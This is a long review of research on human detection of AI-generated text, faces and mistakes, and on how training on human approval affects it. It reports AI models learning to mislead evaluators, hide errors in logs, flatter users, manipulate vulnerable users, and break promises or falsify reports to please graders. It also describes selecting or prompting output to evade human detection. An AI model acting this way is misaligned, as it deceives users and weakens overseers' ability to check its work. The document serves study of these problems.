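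Jakesch and colleagues estimate that people could have reached 58.8% accuracy by relying only on nonsense and repetition. Their rule classified a profile as generated if at least a third of the crowdworkers who had read it marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. Two or three people usually read each profile, so one person working alone might do worse. Even this rule was wrong about 41% of the time, so although misleading cues explain part of people's failure, such short texts also seem to have contained few good cues.

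### Selecting the texts people would believe

If people's mistakes follow a pattern, software can learn it. Jakesch and colleagues used the answers from the main experiments to build models that predicted whether people would think a human wrote a given profile. One model used the features in the table, and the other was a small version of GPT-2 trained directly on the texts and verdicts. On profiles not used in training, they were right only 57.6% and 58.1% of the time.

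The researchers then had the original generators write many new profiles. They scored the Airbnb profiles with the GPT-2 predictor, the dating profiles with the feature-based one and the freelancers' profiles with both combined. They drew 100 profiles at random from the top-scoring fifth in each setting and mixed them with 100 new human-written profiles and 100 generated ones that they had not selected. About 200 new people saw the mixture in each of the three validation experiments.

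People judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.6% of the ordinary generated profiles and 51.7% of the genuine ones. The effect was largest for freelancer profiles, where people judged 71% of the selected ones to be human. A weak predictor was enough because it didn't have to be right about every profile. The researchers could discard four out of five and keep those most likely to pass as human.

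People did about as well as chance at telling genuine profiles from ordinary generated ones (d′ of about 0), and worse than chance at telling them from the selected ones (d′ of about −0.36). On an even mix of genuine and selected profiles, their accuracy would be 43%.

This is an early direct test of what happens when someone optimizes generated text against human judgment, with measurements before and after the optimization on the same task and with the same people. Jakesch and colleagues only selected from the generators' output, whereas later researchers trained generators on such cues. Selection takes fewer resources, and anyone who can collect a few thousand human judgments can use it on a model they cannot alter.

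### Being believed and being indistinguishable

The experiment gives no reason to think that the selected profiles were more like human writing than the ordinary ones. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can write about family more often without being more intelligent. One of the selected freelancer profiles, for instance, describes a mother of three and grandmother of two who loves to tell stories, but includes almost nothing about the work she could do for a client.

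Selecting generated text that fools readers can also make it easier to detect. Suppose half of all human profiles and half of all generated ones mention family, and the two sets are otherwise identical, so no judge can beat chance. If readers tend to believe profiles that mention family, a scammer can fool more of them by publishing only those. But then every published generated profile mentions family, compared with half of the human ones. A judge who labels profiles that mention family as generated and the rest as human would be right 75% of the time on an equal mix.

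The same could be true of the real experiment. Every selected profile scored in the top fifth of generated profiles. If only a fifth of human profiles scored that high, a judge with access to the predictor could reach 90% accuracy by labeling every high-scoring profile as generated. The actual accuracy depends on how human profiles score. Readers who don't know about the selection gain no advantage from it.

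If generated profiles were indistinguishable from human ones, practice wouldn't help people detect them. If people believe the profiles because of a mistaken idea about families or contractions, correcting that idea could remove the generator's advantage, at least until its operator finds another mistake to exploit. A d′ below zero is a sign of such a mistake, because people must perceive some difference to be wrong more often than chance. It doesn't show that anyone has optimized against them, since the White StyleGAN2 faces produced a negative d′ without any training on human verdicts.

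Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people's mistaken ideas about AI writing could also help them recognize it. AI systems could be given a recognizable "accent" that fits those ideas, so that their writing sounds artificial to people even when it would otherwise pass as human.

### Novices, short texts and little feedback

These studies mostly tested novices on short texts. Clark's workers read five texts each, and participants who judged the dating and freelancer profiles typically spent about 14 seconds on each one. The results therefore leave open whether some people can recognize generated text, and practised readers have since done far better on whole articles.

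The complaint that participants lacked feedback is weaker. Accuracy rose to 59% when Nightingale and Farid gave feedback on every face, while Jakesch and colleagues gave it on every freelancer profile and found no improvement. But 12 profiles, about half of them generated, are very few to learn from. The freelancer result rules out quick learning from feedback alone, but it is little evidence about the effect of weeks of practice.

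More recent research hasn't settled how far the near-chance result extends. In the studies Ramos reviewed, only 2 of 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%, compared with all 3 for voices. However, Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges, not the number of judgments, so two people who identified application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy don't count as clearly better than chance. Many of the text studies had fewer than 25 judges, so failing to beat chance by this standard is weak evidence that people were guessing.

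The objection is much weaker against the selection experiments. The same novices judged ordinary and selected profiles of similar length under the same conditions, so their inexperience can't explain why they believed the selected ones 14 percentage points more often. Their inexperience does limit who the result applies to, because the predictors learned from novices' verdicts, and profiles chosen to exploit novices' mistakes might not fool someone who relies on different cues. No one tested whether the participants would have learned to spot the selected profiles after seeing more of them.

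The people who have to judge fraud and propaganda are often novices. They may do even worse outside an experiment, where nobody has warned them that some of what they are reading is fake. Ivory and colleagues note that such a warning should make people more suspicious than usual, yet their participants still tended to call faces and voices real.

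## 2024 and 2025: training on human approval makes mistakes harder to see

Judges may also have to decide whether an answer is right. In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured how training models on human approval affects people's ability to do this. People approved more of the models' answers after this training, but hardly any more of the answers were right. Other researchers have since found faults in part of the experiment, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the way companies normally train models.

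### How approval and correctness come apart

Developers train a model to score well with the reward model and hope that human ratings and correctness improve as well. They may not, because a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimizing for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. Raters approve 80% of the right answers, 80% of the wrong answers that come with a polished argument, and 20% of the other wrong answers. At first only 5 of the 50 wrong answers are polished, so raters approve 40 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Approval is then a decent guide, since about 75% of approved answers are right.

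Now suppose that training rewards approval, and that polish is easier to learn than the subject. Once all 50 wrong answers are polished, raters approve 40 of those too. Approval has risen from 53% to 80%, although the model's answers are no more accurate and the raters judge them the same way as before. An approved answer is now as likely to be wrong as right.

The strength of the optimization also matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes a simple method in which a system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Raising N strengthens the optimization and makes the winning score more extreme. An extreme score can come from an excellent answer or from one that the reward model badly overrates. If excellent answers are rare, most winners may be overrated.

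Human ratings can be a weak signal even before anyone optimizes for them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and they did not notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also corrupted some of the preferences used to train reward models. When the corruption was enough to halve the reward signal, the models' scores on the standard accuracy test had barely changed, so a developer relying on that test could easily miss the problem.

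### Testing people before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

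The researchers trained the reading model separately with each of two rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind. The other came from a general reward model trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for the programming task, so they first studied how people checked programs. Because people typically wrote two or three simple tests, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts and higher than the 0.49 between true correctness and people's verdicts.

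Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. All of them had passed a trial round, which the researchers used to drop people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

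The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Correctness barely improved in any of the three training runs, but people's verdicts changed considerably.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
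| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. A change in the difficulty of the questions therefore can't explain the increase.

The programming figures suggest that people became worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, rather than more lenient. Leniency would have led them to approve more right programs as well as more wrong ones. Approving another wrong program raises approval and error by the same amount, while approving another right one raises approval and lowers error. Approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, so if correctness stayed the same, nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, error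 rose by much more than approval, which implies that people also rejected more right answers. Their error rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the run, so a few gullible people can't account for these results. The evaluators also kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

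### What made the mistakes convincing

Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, and evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were subtler. The arguments still contained invented or selectively quoted evidence, but it fit the claim better.

Wrong programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes evaluators looked for first, and their tangled structure made them harder to follow. Evaluators had to rely more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The model's earlier attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

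Training had therefore removed some of the signs people used to recognize errors. Preference training can also leave a recognizable writing style, so readers may find it easier to tell that a machine wrote an answer even as its errors become harder to spot.

Software didn't do much better at spotting these errors. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than chance on the programs from this experiment.

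To test whether the reward caused the problem, the researchers trained models on true correctness instead and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, the models weren't rewarded for good explanations, so their arguments tended to be unconvincing and people often said they were unsure. In the programming task, people became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. Whether reinforcement learning makes mistakes harder to see therefore depends on what the reward measures.

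### The dispute over the evidence

In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which is roughly 3,700 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained on human approval, so the result comes from people who could barely do the task to begin with. Wen and colleagues fairly defend the time limit by pointing out that real feedback often comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on it. They also acknowledge that they didn't vary the evaluators' skill, and the experiment can't show whether experts with a whole afternoon would have been misled too.

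Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the experiment, but found in its code that the reading model was given only about the first 480 tokens of each story during training. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% as insufficient. The reward models were given none of the story. A model trained this way can rarely work out the right answer, and its reward can't depend on whether the answer matches the story, but it can still learn to sound convincing.

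Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, this time giving both models the full stories. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they also asked to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they hid the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore seems to have depended partly on the older model or how it was prompted.

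According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the missing information was intentional, because human raters also work with limited information. The critics answer that Wen's paper never mentions this and presents the setup as standard practice. The reply justifies using a weak judge better than it justifies withholding most of the story from the model being trained. A busy rater may well skip most of a long passage, but a developer would normally try to give the model enough information to answer the question.

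The control run rewarded true correctness, which removed the raters' weaknesses from the reward. It also removed the reward model that had no access to the story, so either change could explain the improvement.

Chandna and colleagues didn't run the human study again for the new experiment, so nobody knows whether their repaired model's mistakes were easier or harder to spot than the ones it made before training. The model was still wrong 28% of the time, and a model's remaining errors can become more convincing even as it becomes more accurate.

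The programming result is less affected, but Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and that a 384-token limit on the model's programs may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They didn't repeat the training for this task.

People who had the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained against a judge that couldn't check the facts, and these measurements are not in dispute. They are good evidence that such training can make errors harder to see, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF, where the model and the judge usually have more information.

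### Judges who see only part of what happened

People who judge an AI system's work often can't see all of it, especially when the system carries out a long task and they see only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in such cases. In its simplest example, an AI assistant installs software and a person rates its work from the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a particular package, the person can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

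Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user, no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −5, because the user is left with a broken system and no warning. Installation works half the time, and success shows up in the log either way. The true average values are

- installing openly: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) = 4
- installing and hiding errors: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−5) = 2.5

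Now suppose a person who sees nothing about the package in the log believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant didn't try to install it. This person values the silent log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1, which is better than the −2 for a visible failure. Hiding errors then seems to be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5, more than the 4 for installing openly, so training on this person's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. The advantage disappears only if the person puts the chance of a hidden failure at 40% or higher. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their own version of the example, and their simulations matched it exactly.

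Making the user more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which produces pages of text the user would rather not read. If the user too readily assumes that silence means the assistant skipped the job, training teaches the assistant to produce the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real value to make a better impression. They call the hidden errors deceptive inflation.

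They also proved that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the behavior that looks best isn't the behavior that is best. Let G be the true value of what the system did, and G_obs the value a person would expect from the visible part. The person overestimates by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) or underestimates by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Averaged over everything the system does,

G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻

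RLHF favors the behavior with the highest G_obs. If that behavior has a higher G_obs but a lower G than the truly best behavior, its E⁺ − E⁻ must also be larger. Either people overestimate the system more, or the system gives up some performance to make them underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.

The theory also covers a person who knows exactly how the trained system tends to behave and reasons perfectly about it. Even without seeing any of the work, this person would make estimates that are right on average, so RLHF would train the system toward the true goal. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The person who trusts a silent log goes wrong because training has made hidden failures more common than the person believes. To keep up, raters would have to revise such beliefs every time training changed the system.

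Another approach is to correct for what the rater couldn't see. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning process, and in three of four simulated cases this produced the best behavior where ordinary RLHF had not. But the method requires knowing those beliefs, and sometimes even perfect knowledge of them isn't enough. For example, when an installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the user's preference between the two can't be learned from any number of ratings. Lang and colleagues also suggest having people examine some cases in full, or letting them question the system about what it did. Other researchers have tried improving the checker as the generator trains.

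### Approval from users

A commercial product also provided evidence that people's approval can mislead developers. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

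According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated behavior tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. By April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later promised to block releases over such behavior problems even when user tests look good.

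This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes. The case also concerns flattery more than factual errors. Still, approval failed as a check much as Goodhart's law predicts, since users' ratings helped shape the model and users' reactions then helped justify releasing it. The problem was obvious enough to come to light within days of the release, but a subtler one might take longer to notice.

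In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who looked at a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation. Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen's experiment, but those critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

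*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that satisfaction and misleading language rose together after RLHF. More than 80% of the model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test of AI assistants in a marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading.

### Training for persuasion

If training on approval can reward misleading answers as a side effect, training directly for persuasion might do more harm. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would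 change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

With two open Llama 3.1 models, this selection increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. When the models instead imitated successful conversations, their accuracy rose by 4.89 points, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. As with the selected dating and freelancer profiles in the 2023 study, the winning replies came from a generator that didn't need retraining.

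The most persuasive setups combined the best choices of model, instructions and training. In these conversations, the AI made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. So a reward for changing people's minds can reduce accuracy even if false claims are no more convincing than true ones, as long as the reward doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

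The largest drop in accuracy was between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had trained the two versions differently but hadn't disclosed how, so the comparison can't show that training on human approval caused the drop. The experiments also measured changes of opinion, not whether people could pick out the false claims, so they don't show that people got worse at spotting them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

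### Models that side with their grader

A model might learn which kinds of answers earn high scores, or it might learn more generally to work out what its grader wants and provide it. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader and the developer want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

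The researchers took two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, it was the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the job.

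The copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In both cases, the models tended to follow the grader rather than the company's leadership. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

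Højmark and colleagues also tried harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions again sided more with the grader, though the increase was smaller and less certain on some tests. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced much less change, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better.

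The graders in this study were automatic, and nobody measured whether people became worse at spotting errors. The study matters for human judges because a model's good test results may depend on which behavior it has learned the examiner rewards. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under that condition would have had little reason to expect its behavior under the other.

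## 2025 and 2026: practice and instruction restore an edge

People can regain much of the accuracy that novices had lost by 2023, at least at telling whether a person or a machine made something. In 2025, five experienced readers told human-written newspaper and magazine articles from machine-written ones almost without error. Other researchers raised people's accuracy with feedback, or with lessons lasting five minutes to an hour. No one in these experiments had to find mistakes in an answer, so the results don't show that people can reverse the losses that Wen and colleagues measured.

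### Five readers and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge 300 nonfiction articles in five batches of 60. Half of the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The freelancers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation for every article, and nobody told them which answers were right.

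In the first batch, four people who had little experience with AI, or didn't use it for writing, caught 56.7% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones. That is a d′ of about 0.1, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often used AI for writing and editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 4.0%, a d′ of about 3.2. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

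The five were not typical AI users. One came from the original group of freelancers. For the rest, Russell and colleagues recruited ten frequent AI users with a background in writing or editing and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the original group. Five passed, and the four who then got at least 54 of the 60 articles in the first batch right joined the five. The high scores on that batch are partly a result of selection, since nobody with a low score could join. The other four batches were new to everyone, so they are a fairer test. On those, the five readers caught an average of 85.5% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones.

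They also had more text to judge, and spent longer on it, than the novices in earlier studies. The articles typically ran 600 to 800 words, and the readers spent five minutes or more on each, while the people who judged dating profiles had about 70 words and took 14 seconds.

The table shows the percentage of generated articles each reader caught and, in brackets, the percentage of human articles they wrongly flagged.

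| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, reworded | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
| 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

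Much of what the readers knew carried over from one model to another. Three who had never used Claude still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. During the study, OpenAI released o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and four of the five readers recognized its writing at once.

### What the readers noticed

Readers cited word choice in 53% of their explanations. They knew which words AI assistants overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They cited sentence structure in 36%, including lists of exactly three things and the "not only ... but also" construction. They cited grammar in about a quarter, because the generated articles rarely contained the small slips that people make, and a lack of originality in almost as many. Readers also noticed that quoted experts all sounded like each other and like the rest of the article. One reader noticed recurring names. Someone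 called Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude.

The less experienced freelancers looked at some of the same features but drew the wrong conclusions, much as crowdworkers had in 2021. They took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they believed that people write more grammatically than machines.

An expert can lose an edge quickly. Reader 3 caught every article by Claude but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, which used more contractions and slang. The reader took informality as a sign of a human author, mentioning formality in two-thirds of the explanations for o1-pro but in none for the second and third batches. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues asked all five readers what signs they looked for and then told o1-pro to avoid those signs. Reader 3 caught none of the resulting articles. Reader 1 still caught 90% but also flagged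 nearly a quarter of the human ones.

The majority vote held up because the readers relied on different cues. A majority takes three votes out of five, so with one reader wrong about every disguised article, the group caught an article only if at least three of the other four readers did. If a second reader had failed in the same way, the remaining three would all have had to be right. At their individual rates, the group would then have caught between 73% and 84% of the articles, assuming that their errors were independent. If three readers had failed this way, it would have caught none. A group of experts who had all learned from the same list of tells might therefore be much easier to fool.

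The difference between one expert and five matters most when generated articles are rare. Across all five batches, the average reader caught 87% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If 5% of articles were generated, fewer than half of that reader's accusations would be right. The majority vote didn't flag any of the 150 human articles, though its true rate of false accusations could be as high as about 2%. Even then, more than 70% of the group's accusations would be right. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 an article, which is practical for a publisher checking a disputed essay but not for a busy forum.

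### Learning from feedback

It isn't clear how the five readers became so good. They worked with AI text regularly, but so did the six recruits who failed to qualify. People with an eye for style may be more likely both to become editors and to recognize AI writing. Russell and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use AI, so their study can't separate practice from talent.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, provide better evidence that people can learn, because they randomly chose who got immediate feedback. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same Czech text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o, and participants had to pick the human one. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%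 for those who had to wait until the end.

A general suspicion of AI can't explain this, because one passage in every pair was generated. On the usual assumptions, the figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 without feedback and 0.55 with it. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group and didn't rise in the other group. Since the 65.1% includes the early pairs, the feedback group was probably doing somewhat better by the end. The gain from feedback is about twice what Clark and colleagues achieved with their best short lesson.

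Participants tended to assume that a person had written the more readable passage, but they found the generated one easier to read about 70% of the time. Feedback taught them, among other things, to rely less on this assumption, though they didn't drop it entirely. Nobody in the feedback group was wrong again and again, but a few people in the group without feedback were, presumably because they were following a bad rule.

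With feedback, high confidence also went with high accuracy. Without it, people were less accurate the more confident they felt, and those who chose the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. A teacher deciding whether to accuse a student may benefit as much from knowing when to doubt their own judgment as from judging more accurately.

How often people used AI made no difference to their accuracy in either group. This is compatible with the results of Russell and colleagues, whose readers spent their time editing and writing with AI, whereas Milička and colleagues asked only how often people used it. But the finding suggests that ordinary exposure won't make most people good judges.

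The task may have been unusually easy to learn. The passages appeared side by side and continued the same text, which makes differences easier to see. That may be why feedback helped here but made no difference to people judging freelancers' profiles. Milička and colleagues also set GPT-4o to choose the most likely next word every time, which tends to make text repetitive. In the example they print, a mushroom expert begins four sentences in a row with "I love".

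### Teaching people to look for flaws in faces

Training people to spot generated faces usually means showing them common flaws. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, the lesson took about five minutes. Participants saw six faces from StyleGAN3 with the flaws pointed out, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. They then judged ten practice faces, learned the answers, and looked at the flaws again.

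| Group | Generated faces caught, without and with the lesson | d′, without and with the lesson | Right answers on pairs, without and with the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | 41%, 64% | 0.02, 0.74 | 54%, 64% |
| Ordinary participants | 31%, 51% | −0.49, −0.07 | 42%, 48% |

The lesson improved sensitivity (d′) and also shifted the criterion. People who hadn't had the lesson tended to call faces real, while those who had showed no clear bias. Sensitivity also improved on the test with pairs, but only by about half as much. Different people took part with and without the lesson, but nothing suggests that the trained group was more able to begin with. The super-recognizers in that group scored slightly lower on some face recognition tests than the untrained super-recognizers.

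The lesson only brought ordinary people up to chance. They stopped seeing generated faces as more real than real ones, but still couldn't tell the two apart. Super-recognizers started higher and gained about as much, which suggests that they weren't already relying on the flaws it taught. In another study, by the Australian National University, some ordinary participants outperformed some super-recognizers, according to the university's summary, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*.

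Teaching people to spot fakes by their flaws works only while the fakes have those flaws. The super-recognizer study cites earlier work on morphed passport photos, which blend two people's faces into one. People learned to spot morphs that had blurred hair and jawlines. When researchers removed those flaws and taught people about subtler ones, such as overly smooth skin, the training had no effect.

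Looking for flaws can also make people too suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), 184 people judged real faces alongside faces from StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model. Halfway through, some participants had a lesson on examining a face region by region for flaws, while the others took a coffee break. Those who had the lesson then caught more of the generated faces than the others did, but they also called more of the real ones fake. Kamali and colleagues describe a similar result from Chen and colleagues, who raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. That is a net gain of about 7 points when half the faces are real, but it could easily be a loss when most of them are.

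### Teaching people to use their overall impression

Dawel and colleagues built on Miller's finding that untrained viewers misread their own impressions of generated faces. They directed people's attention to six qualities without telling them how to use them. As Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains, generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

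All 45 participants improved, and the best became almost perfect. The tests used faces they had not trained on, and a separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice at the test didn't explain the gains. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online with new people. MacLaurin (2026) reports in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour and that people also became faster. In the super-recognizer study, people who had learned to look for flaws took roughly twice as long over each face as those who had not.

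Average accuracy nearly doubled, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the change came from sensitivity and how much from added suspicion. After the training, but not before, people were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Added suspicion alone wouldn't be expected to produce that difference.

Dawel and colleagues argue that overall impressions may be a more durable guide than flaws, because developers can fix a malformed ear, whereas the tendency to produce average faces comes from how generators work. A generator learns the patterns that millions of faces share, so it tends to produce typical ones. This is plausible for StyleGAN, the only family of generators they tested. But Ivory and colleagues found the reverse pattern with Adobe Firefly's faces, so people who had learned to distrust average faces might do worse on those. In ANU's *Humans trained to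 spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team still needs to find out whether the training works on other generators.

### The analysts' lesson

Kamali and colleagues taught their 32 intelligence analysts with a much wider range of pictures, including full-body shots and groups of people. The half-hour lesson used seven real photographs and 50 images generated by Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly, which were current diffusion models in 2024. It covered malformed bodies, waxy or overly cinematic style, objects that couldn't work, impossible shadows and reflections, and scenes that make no historical or cultural sense. The real photographs also had oddities, such as compression marks, to teach analysts not to treat every oddity as evidence of AI.

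Kamali and colleagues attribute the 9-point gain mainly to real photographs. They report that accuracy rose 14 points on those and a statistically insignificant 4 points on generated images. In Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), Matthew Groh, who taught the lesson, calls recognizing real images the hardest part of the task. A viewer can identify a fake from a single flaw but has to rule out all such flaws to conclude that an image is real.

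The paper's own figures, however, imply a smaller gain that came mostly from catching fakes. One group of analysts went from 72% to 73% after the lesson, and the other went from 68% to 78%, so the average gain is between 5 and 6 points. The published 9 points is the difference between the two groups' gains, 10 minus 1. But both groups had the same lesson and differed only in which set of images they saw first, so that difference mostly reflects one set being harder than the other.

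| Images | First group, before and after | Second group, before and after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72%, 73% | 68%, 78% | 5 to 6 points |
| Real | 67%, 63% | 61%, 71% | 3 points |
| Generated | 78%, 84% | 77%, 87% | 8 points |

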